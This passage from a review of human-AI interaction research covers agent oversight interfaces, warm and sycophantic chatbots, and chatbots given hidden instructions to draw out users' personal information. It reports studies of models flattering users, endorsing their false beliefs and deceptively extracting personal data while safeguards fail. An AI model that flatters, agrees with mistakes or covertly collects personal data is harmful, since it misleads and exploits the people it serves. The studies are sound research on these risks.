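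Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The researchers had ticked every requirement recorded as met in the trace, even if the agent hadn't met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Ordinary users might do worse than the participants, many of whom repeated the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't bother to do that in daily life. Repeating the task may also have hidden a difference between the two interfaces. A working product would need software to write the checklist and highlight the evidence, and that software would make its own mistakes.

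### Sharing the work in Cocoa and CowPilot

A user who does part of the work herself has more chances to notice a problem before the work is finished. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor that lets scientists share work with a built-in agent. A scientist highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes a plan. She can rewrite each step and assign it either to the agent or to herself. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it stops and waits.

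She can also run the plan one step at a time and correct each result before the next step uses it. If the agent returns a list of papers, she can delete the irrelevant ones and add others she knows. In Magentic-UI, an error in an early step can affect everything after it, and a third of the participants asked for a way to go back, fix one step and continue from there.

Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat window. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output and 15% correcting it, compared with 54% and 3% with the chat window. This suggests that people will correct an agent more often when it is easy to do so. But neither the ratings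 nor the times measure whether participants caught more of the agent's errors.

People also divided the work differently once they knew Cocoa. In the laboratory, most gave nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity. Seven participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and working out what was new about an idea. One often kept the final step, which concerned the project's main innovation, because they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

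CowPilot, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, lets the user and agent share control over individual actions instead of the plan. The agent highlights the button it intends to click and gives its reason (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The user has up to five seconds to object, and if she does nothing, the agent clicks. She can also pause the agent, do a few steps herself and hand control back, and the agent takes her actions into account when it continues.

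Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot with GPT-4o on 27 web tasks. The agent completed 48% of the tasks alone, people completed 89% alone, and the two together completed 95%. In the shared runs, the person performed only 15% of the steps, an average of 1.1 per task. With a much weaker model, the person had to do almost half of the steps, and the shared success rate fell to 81%, lower than for people working alone.

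The users in this test were three of CowPilot's own developers, who knew how the agent tended to fail and had good reason to watch it closely. The difference between 89% and 95% is also fewer than two tasks out of 27. CowPilot doesn't require the user to click "approve", but it counts her silence as approval, so someone who is answering a message when the agent highlights the wrong button will let the action through without having looked. That is a risk for users like those in the Magentic-UI study, who wanted to do other things while the agent worked.

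### Editing a plan and trusting it

Co-planning might also help by making people more critical of the agent. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) reasoned in *Plan-Then-Execute* that editing a plan resembles debugging a program, which encourages people to look for faults. They tested this with 248 people recruited online, a far larger sample than in the Magentic-UI studies.

Each participant did six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The study varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan and, independently, whether they could correct its actions as it carried out the plan or only accept the result. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans out of 5 and counted trust as appropriate if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

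Trust was appropriate in 50% or 51% of cases in all four groups, so editing plans made no difference on average. The results for the group that could not change anything show why the figure was about 50%. The trust figures for the three lower-rated plans can be calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
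|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Most participants trusted every plan. Half the plans were good, so their trust was appropriate about half the time. He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked, with clear, numbered steps that covered most of what the user had asked for. People in the Magentic-UI study had the same difficulty with processes that looked reasonable.

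The measure has a weakness, though. The plan for the credit card bill counted as flawed, but 78% of the runs that used it succeeded, so participants who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The plan for Japan counted as good, but runs that used it nearly always failed. He and colleagues also measured whether people trusted the final results appropriately, which avoids this problem. Those scores were between 64% and 66% in all four groups, so being involved didn't help there either.

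Editing plans raised the success rate in some tasks and lowered it in others. The plan for exchanging currency put both transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Some participants split the step in two, which raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited correct plans. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't correct the agent's actions later.

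Correcting the agent while it worked helped more consistently. For the trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among participants with the same unedited plan, success rose from 6% to 23% when they could step in at that point, though most of those who could step in still failed to correct the choice.

The experiment used a model that was already old in 2025, and participants had no real money or appointments at stake. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer errors to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse. The results also cover only one use of co-planning, finding faults. In the Magentic-UI study, participants mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, which no agent can do for them. Preferences may also explain some of the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject.

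### Making people think before they accept

Plan editing gives people a chance to think critically but doesn't require them to. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 17 of the 121 participants who could edit plans never changed one. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Cognitive forcing, an older idea, goes further. The interface stops the person from accepting an answer quickly and makes her think about the problem first, for instance by asking for her own answer before it shows the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think*, using AI systems that give advice. The designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation of the AI's recommendation.

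However, people tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they performed worse. Cognitive forcing also gave the most help to people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the safer design, and if it did adopt that design, the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking would benefit least.

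The idea is harder to apply to agents than to advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining it with their interface in future work. But a user who had to work out the whole answer first would have no reason to delegate the task, so the interface would have to ask about particular details. It could hide the date on the museum tickets until the buyer typed the date she wanted, which would expose a booking for Sunday. This would not expose the assumption about where she lives, because she doesn't know that her place of residence affects the price. The agent would have to ask her where she lives, and half of the participants in the first Magentic-UI study said they wanted more questions of this kind.

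## Warm and humanlike assistants and reliance on wrong answers

Many companies give their chatbots a friendly tone, and people tend to attribute human qualities to systems that write this way, which is called anthropomorphism. Users who feel at ease with a system may question it less and accept more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on chatbots that answer questions or give advice, and hardly at all on agents that take actions.

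### The same answers in two tones

For *The Decision to Verify*, researchers in the Netherlands asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and gave them a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 to help. They randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm version. To keep the facts the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to say more.

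Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones but was not told this. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test five years later in a study that became more famous. The other questions depended on similar details, which websites also disagree about.

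Participants could check the chatbot's answers by clicking a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary, questioning the chatbot further, or using any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The table gives the effect of the warm tone as an odds ratio, calculated from the published estimates. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the warm chatbot. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if tone had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

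| Outcome | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |
| Chose the right answer overall | 1.20 | 0.225 |
| Asked the chatbot a further question | 0.49 | 0.388 |
| Consulted another AI source | 1.27 | 0.751 |
| Visited an ordinary website | 0.55 | 0.502 |

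Suppose a participant has a 40% chance of agreeing with a particular wrong answer from the neutral chatbot. Her odds of agreeing are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The warm tone multiplies these odds by 2.05, raising them to about 1.37, which is a chance of 1.37 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 58%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 72%, calculated from the published standard error.

The accuracy results suggest that people who agree with more wrong answers also choose fewer right ones, but the results are too uncertain to establish this. The question format may be partly responsible. Each question had four options, so a participant could switch from one wrong option to the chatbot's wrong option, which would raise agreement without changing accuracy.

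The researchers conclude that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Warmth increased agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, and the effect on right answers only just missed significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable whether or not the chatbot is right. Warmth was also significant in only one of the nine published statistical models that included it, although the researchers had predicted greater agreement, which counts in their favour. The chatbots also differed only mildly in warmth. Participants rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7.

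The chatbot's tone made no clear difference to how much people checked its answers, which depended mainly on the person. 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 visited none. Visiting more websites didn't predict accuracy, perhaps because participants stopped once a single page supported the chatbot. Those who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate. Many people dropped out when the researchers asked them to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

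### Three effects of a warm manner

Discussions of warm chatbots often treat three effects as one. A humanlike manner can change how people judge the system, for instance by making it seem more competent. It can also make them less willing to doubt an answer, even if their opinion of the system stays the same. And training a model to be warm can change the answers it gives.

*The Decision to Verify* is mainly about users' willingness to doubt, since both chatbots presented the same facts. Telling users that a friendly system is no more reliable than a curt one could correct their judgement of it, but would not fix a model that has become less accurate.

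### Training for warmth and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth changes a model's answers. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small open model Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

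| Type of question | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical examination questions | 8.6 points |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Before warmth training, the models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. For example, most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response", according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers from the Oxford Internet Institute.

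The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote. It widened to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness and to 11 points when it stated a false belief, but narrowed to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for the model. In one example, a user writes that she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

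The average of 7.4 points is a better guide to the effect of warmth training on a typical answer than the larger figures that have circulated. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced the study by saying that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates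 ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested cold training on only two models, and its title made a stronger claim than the later version's.

The cold models show that retraining alone doesn't cause the errors, but the warm replies used for training may still have been faulty. GPT-4o may have dropped caveats or softened corrections when it made replies friendlier, and the researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies by hand. If GPT-4o did weaken the replies, the warm models learned to be vague from their training examples, and better examples might produce a model that is both warm and accurate.

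Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues did not see this effect in their test of refusals. Cheung and Yang instead train models on conversations in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming reply, so that the model doesn't learn to associate warmth with giving in. They report better safety results on four models. This suggests the harm depends partly on the training data, though it doesn't show that the same method would prevent factual errors.

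The five models in the warmth study date from 2024, and large companies may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many smaller developers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple methods like those in the study.

More errors and less doubt would compound each other. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a user accepts 40% of the wrong answers, or 8. Warmth training raises the number of wrong answers to about 27, and the friendlier tone raises her acceptance of them to 58%, as in the earlier example. She now accepts

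27 × 58% ≈ 16

wrong answers, twice as many as before. Her overreliance rate has risen by less than half, because it leaves out the additional mistakes the chatbot makes. No experiment has measured the two effects together, so the true combined effect could be larger or smaller.

### Sycophancy, trust and the wish to return

A model can also endorse a user's mistakes in a neutral tone. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in advice about personal conduct, where a model can flatter someone without stating anything false.

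They first tested 11 widely used models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged that the writer behaved badly, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect on people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

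| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the first and third experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies reported 6% to 8% more trust in the AI's ability and 6% to 9% more in its integrity. They were also 13% more willing to consult it again about similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, since it makes their products more popular. Companies face the same conflict with cognitive forcing, which can reduce overreliance but which users tend to like less.

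The experiments had no neutral comparison because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took their attempts at neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of praise with the effect of criticism, and some participants may have felt less sure of themselves because the other chatbot had criticized them. The experiments also measured willingness to return only as a stated intention after one session, so they don't show that anyone came to depend on a chatbot.

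The findings only partly fit the definition of overreliance. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict serves as the standard, and participants who felt they were in the right contradicted it. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so participants who became more certain they were right may have been correct.

The first experiment varied tone separately from content, with half of the replies warm and humanlike and half machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but people were influenced by whether the reply took their side. This seems to conflict with *The Decision to Verify*, but the tasks were very different. People choosing between two contradictory websites may have little to go on except how an answer sounds, while people who are told they did nothing wrong welcome the message whatever its tone.

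### Different responses to humanlike design

Other researchers have examined how a humanlike manner affects people's judgement of a system, with results that vary by person and country. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) ran an online experiment in which 1,256 people used a system that gave financial advice. The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, based on a system's apparent competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on its apparent care and goodwill. Overall, people who found the system more humanlike trusted it more in both ways and thought it less risky to follow the advice.

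The pattern depended on how much people knew about finance. Participants who found the system more humanlike tended to see less risk and have more confidence in its competence if they knew little about finance, but to see more risk if they knew a lot. Humanlike design may therefore reassure the people who are least able to spot bad advice. Drawing on earlier research, Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable participants may have seen a chatty manner as unprofessional.

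Their main results depend on how humanlike each participant found the system, which the researchers could not assign at random. Someone who already trusts a system may describe it as more humanlike because of that trust, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Perceived risk also doesn't measure reliance directly, since a person can think advice is safe and still reject it. Feeling less risk is also appropriate if the advice is good.

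*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 468 measured effects from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human partner or an artificial one that performed equally well. It uses "agent" broadly, for chatbots, virtual characters and robots.

People rated artificial partners as less likeable and less competent than human ones and held them less responsible for outcomes, but showed no significant difference in trust. There was strong evidence that people behaved similarly towards both, for example in relying on a partner when the outcome was uncertain, but the evidence that they felt similar trust was ambiguous. People may therefore rely on a system about as much as on a person while thinking less highly of it. Similarly, participants in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment trusted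 a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

This is a reason to doubt that people overrely on a system only if it seems human. But Zhou and colleagues compared artificial partners with people, not warm systems with neutral ones, so their results can't show what a friendlier tone adds. Most of the social ratings and the feelings of trust also varied widely between studies, so we can infer little about any particular product from an average.

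In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google made a chatbot more humanlike and tested it in several countries. People in every country attributed more human qualities to it, but trust and engagement did not increase everywhere. Some design choices that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from the combination of design and culture, not from humanlike design itself.

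Google sells such systems and has an interest in that conclusion, but the finding is still a reason for caution about generalising from studies such as that of Cheng and colleagues, who recruited only people in the United States. However, the cross-national result concerns trust and engagement, and either can stay the same while people accept more wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it, and 4 of those 7 counted it as a reason not to.

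### Chatbots that advise and agents that act

None of these experiments had people supervise a warm agent while it carried out a task. *The Decision to Verify* and the studies by Reani, Cheng and Schimmelpfennig and their colleagues used systems that converse or advise, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users. The meta-analysis includes robots and partners in games, but the 23 kinds of response it covers don't include approving, interrupting or reversing an agent's actions.

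Warmth may matter less in a permission prompt that shows only a raw command than in a plan or closing summary, where an agent has more room to sound reassuring. Users in the tests of Magentic-UI and in the experiment by He and colleagues already trusted work that looked sensible, and a friendly summary might make them more likely to trust it.

Agreeing with a user's mistake could do more damage when the assistant is an agent. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon wrongly believes a fare is refundable and writes, "This fare is refundable, so go ahead and book it." An agent that agrees buys the ticket, while a chatbot would leave the booking to her. Models trained to be warm made more errors when the user had stated a false belief, but nobody has yet tested whether they also act on such beliefs more often.

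### Plainer wording and expressed doubt

The simplest remedy is to make systems write less like people. *The Decision to Verify* gives this some support, since participants agreed less with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues think changing the style is unlikely to reduce sycophancy's influence, because a machine-like reply that took the user's side was as influential as a warm one. Plainer wording can at most reduce the effect of tone. It doesn't stop a model from endorsing false beliefs, which is the more serious problem.

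A developer can also choose not to make the model warm, since cold training did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. Ibrahim and colleagues also told three models to be warm without retraining them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did after warmth training, but it still dropped by up to 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs.

Neither step would stop people from treating a system as a person. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, cite psychological research in which people attributed human qualities to things with no obvious humanlike features. They argue that designers need to manage anthropomorphism as a hazard rather than simply minimise it.

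Another remedy is for the system to express uncertainty, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the phrase appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong, and consider two chatbots that each hedge some of them:

| | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Share of hedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
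| Hedges at random | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Hedges selectively | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |

A user learns nothing from the random hedges, because one answer in five is wrong with or without a hedge. If they make her more cautious, most of the answers she rejects because of them will be right. She can use the selective hedges to decide which answers to check, but she still has to remember that 8 of the 80 answers without a hedge are wrong.

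In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The paper also summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on expressions of uncertainty in answers to medical questions, in which participants who searched the web agreed less blindly and answered more accurately. Even so, people with access to the AI did worse overall than people without it.

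### Rules on humanlike design and what they may cost

Governments have started to regulate humanlike AI systems directly. China introduced rules on human-like AI interaction services in July 2026. Rules in this area can require companies to disclose that a system is an AI, limit how warm or humanlike it acts, or hold companies responsible for what it tells people. The evidence differs for each approach.

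Telling people that a reply came from an AI does little against sycophancy, since participants who believed this were influenced as much as those who believed a person had written the reply. Disclosure may still be worthwhile as protection against deception. The evidence on tone gives only weak support for limiting how warm or humanlike an assistant sounds, and the cross-national results suggest that a limit that reduces misplaced trust in one country may have no effect on it in another, or may even increase it.

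Cheng and colleagues favour regulating content, and suggest that regulators require companies to test, before release, how often a model endorses users' actions and how far it could reinforce harmful views. These tests would measure the behaviour that changed people's judgement in the experiments. Regulators would need a standard for when endorsement is excessive, which is easy to set for a forged signature but harder for a family quarrel. The forum's verdicts reflect the norms of one online community, though Cheng and colleagues obtained similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

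Restrictions on warmth could also remove some benefits. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which humanlike features made interaction easier and more socially appropriate, strengthened emotional connection, and in some cases helped people judge how far to trust a system. Some of the reported benefits, such as a stronger intention to buy, go to the company. An easier conversation also does little good if it leads a person to follow bad medical advice.

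Less warmth might also increase underreliance. Take the estimates from *The Decision to Verify* at face value, and suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right. With a neutral tone, a user accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The warm tone raises these shares to about 82% and 58%. She therefore accepts about

90 × 12% ≈ 11 more right answers and 10 × 18% ≈ 2 more wrong ones.

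A limit on warmth would then prevent two mistakes and cause eleven. It could still be worthwhile for a chatbot that gives medical advice, where a wrong answer can injure someone, but probably not for one that recommends films. The estimate for right answers narrowly missed significance, so the benefit may not exist, but the experiment gives no more reason to dismiss the benefit than the harm.

Developers might be able to keep the warmth and remove the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They don't know whether either method would preserve both qualities. If one did, the model could tell the traveller that it understands why she wants the matter settled, and that the fare is not refundable.

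## Chatbots that draw out personal information

A chatbot's humanlike manner may lead people to accept more wrong answers and to say more about themselves. Researchers call sharing personal information with a system "self-disclosure". Some of it is necessary, since a chatbot can't plan a safe diet for someone without knowing about her allergies. Self-disclosure becomes a problem when people reveal more than the task requires, or when the system's owner will misuse what they reveal.

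### Four ways of asking

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that tested chatbots designed to collect personal information on 502 people. The researchers combined four sets of hidden instructions with each of three freely available language models to make 12 chatbots, and assigned 40 to 45 participants to each. Participants could talk about anything they liked and knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, they learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data.

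The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect personal details. The direct chatbot openly asked for them throughout the conversation. The benefit-first chatbot dealt with the user's question before asking for them. The reciprocal chatbot also did this, and it offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality and no judgement.

The researchers used a language model to count the personal details in each conversation, in 103 categories from names to credit card numbers. Its counts agreed well with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations. The researchers also compared some participants' answers with their profiles on the recruitment platform, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. The last column shows how many of those 40 people used each chatbot, calculated from the published percentages.

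| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | People confirmed to have lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, mostly close to none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| Benefit-first | About as many as the direct chatbot | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than the direct chatbot, more than the ordinary one | Lowest of the three that collected data | 4 |

More than 90% of the people who used a data-collecting chatbot disclosed personal information. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health problems. The largest model collected the most information, partly because it asked several questions at once.

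The paper shows the amounts only in a chart. King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) states that malicious chatbots can make people reveal up to 12.5 times more. This ratio is a poor guide to how much people revealed, because the ordinary chatbot obtained almost nothing, so even a few details would be many times more.

### Fewer details, but more of them true

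The press release also calls the reciprocal approach the most effective, although the direct and benefit-first chatbots obtained significantly more personal information. The description makes sense only if "effective" means collecting true information without alarming anyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that a direct chatbot obtains 20 details from a user, 6 of them false, and a reciprocal one obtains 15, 1 of them false. Both obtain 14 true details, but whoever runs the direct chatbot doesn't know which 6 to discard, and its user is more likely to have noticed that it was collecting personal information.

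The benefit-first and reciprocal chatbots are the most useful to compare because they asked for personal data about equally often and their instructions differed mainly in the sympathetic additions. The additions reduced how much people disclosed, but they also made the requests seem more relevant and better justified, and far fewer people lied. Participants rated the reciprocal chatbot about the same as the ordinary one on relevance, justification and trust.

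One reason is that sympathy makes a question seem innocent. The reciprocal chatbots' questions usually followed from what the person had just said, so they looked like interest in the problem. By contrast, when a participant who was thinking of changing jobs told a benefit-first chatbot about awkward relations with colleagues, it asked what had happened, then asked for the participant's name and age. The participant accepted that these questions might help with the colleagues, but had wanted advice on applying for jobs and felt that the chatbot had strayed from the subject. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots, and one felt as if they were "being interrogated", but none reported discomfort with the reciprocal ones.

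People also tend to respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own. This makes sense between friends, because each learns something they could use against the other, but a chatbot risks nothing by telling a personal story. People may still reciprocate with chatbots. A meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found strong evidence that people disclose about as much to artificial partners as to human ones, though the pooled studies date from 2003 to 2024 and so don't cover the newest systems.

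The stories may not have contributed to the effect, however. A few participants found them "inauthentic", while nobody objected to the supportive tone. The trial tested sympathy, stories and the promise of confidentiality together, so its results can't separate their effects.

Zhan and colleagues also invited 50 other people to fill in a form, supposedly to personalise a chatbot. Only 12 of them (24%) gave any information, compared with 93% of those who talked to the reciprocal chatbot based on the largest model. Conversation probably draws out more information than a form, but this comparison exaggerates the difference, because people could skip the form with one click, whereas those talking to a chatbot had to avoid its questions repeatedly.

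### Assistants with no instruction to collect data

The ordinary chatbot ran on the same models as the others but obtained very little personal information. So people in the trial disclosed more to the other chatbots because someone had told those chatbots to ask. Every sympathetic chatbot was also collecting data, so the results can't show whether a friendly assistant draws out more than a curt one.

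The ordinary chatbot's result does not show that people withhold personal information from ordinary assistants. Zhan and colleagues cite an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations in which users had shared medical records and payslips. Someone who wants a payslip explained has a reason to paste it in, but participants making conversation for a study seldom had one.

Users of ordinary assistants can't see the instructions behind a chatbot, which is the main reason the trial matters to them. Zhan and colleagues got chatbots to draw out personal information using only written instructions, with no special training of the models, and the models' built-in safeguards didn't prevent it. OpenAI's store alone offers more than 3 million custom chatbots made by other people. Users can recognise a chatbot that openly asks for personal data, but participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot as much as the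 harmless one. Zhan and colleagues therefore want the companies that run such stores to audit the chatbots in them, because expecting users to detect the deception is unreasonable.

The trial covered a single session on a university's system, and participants may have trusted the university. But they lied to some of the chatbots about details the researchers already had, which suggests their caution was real. A longer relationship with a chatbot could weaken that caution or give people time to become suspicious.

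### Five days with a personalised assistant

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, which might make users feel known and encourage them to say more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells such an assistant. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or showing appreciation.

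All participants first completed a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Memory:** the chatbot received a summary of the participant's earlier sessions.
- **Survey:** the chatbot received a summary of the participant's questionnaire.
- **Control:** the chatbot received no personal information and started afresh every day.

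Participants rated each day how intimate or deep the conversation had been. After the fifth session, they reported how much they had disclosed, such as their deepest feelings, and whether they regretted sharing information. The table gives the differences from the control group as Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, measures a difference in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
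| Intimacy of the conversation, first session | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Additional change in intimacy per session | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Overall self-disclosure after five days | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Regret about sharing | 0.08 | 0.13 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In all three conditions, people found the conversations slightly more intimate with each session (d = 0.12), so repeated use mattered more than personalisation. Small effects remain possible, because Akbulut and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of 0.30 or more with 380 people per condition and ended up with about 330.

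A language model also counted the separate disclosures in what participants wrote. The average was 3.34 per conversation in the memory condition and 3.04 in the control condition, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. The adjusted p-value was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The count also grew faster with memory. The published estimates imply that it rose by about 1.0 between the first and fifth sessions, compared with 0.6 in the control condition.

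The two measures can disagree because they capture different things. The count treats every statement about oneself equally, so "I prefer red wine over white" adds as much as a diagnosis. Most of the additional disclosures in the memory condition were opinions and personal experiences, and a person could easily add a few of these without finding the conversation any deeper. A more worrying possibility is that people don't notice how much they are telling a chatbot that remembers it. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how sensitive each disclosure was, which the study did not do. The count was also an exploratory analysis, so another study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

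The result on regret is also inconclusive. According to a figure caption, survey-based personalisation may increase regret, but the estimate is 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.32 based on the published standard error. Participants also answered before they had experienced any consequences. People usually come to regret a disclosure when somebody misuses it, and nobody had the chance to do that during five days of confidential research.

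Participants in all three conditions found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI after the study than before, which may matter more in the long run. Their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from AI shifted less. The study had no group that skipped the conversations, so it can't prove that the conversations caused the change.

The two experiments' results are compatible. Zhan and colleagues told their chatbots to collect personal details, which had a large effect on what people revealed. Akbulut and colleagues told theirs to use details they already had, which had at most a small effect. Conversations about relationships also invite personal stories from the start, so personalisation could add less.

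### Disclosure by granting access

A chatbot user chooses each thing she types, but someone using an agent can disclose thousands of things by granting access once. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon connects her mailbox so that the agent can find the dates of her conference. The agent needs only one message, but it can now also read her test results, her bank statements and her sister's account of a divorce. She may not remember that these are in her mailbox.

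The agent can also pass the information on while carrying out a task. The user therefore has to consider what the agent may see and what it may share with others, and she can misjudge either.

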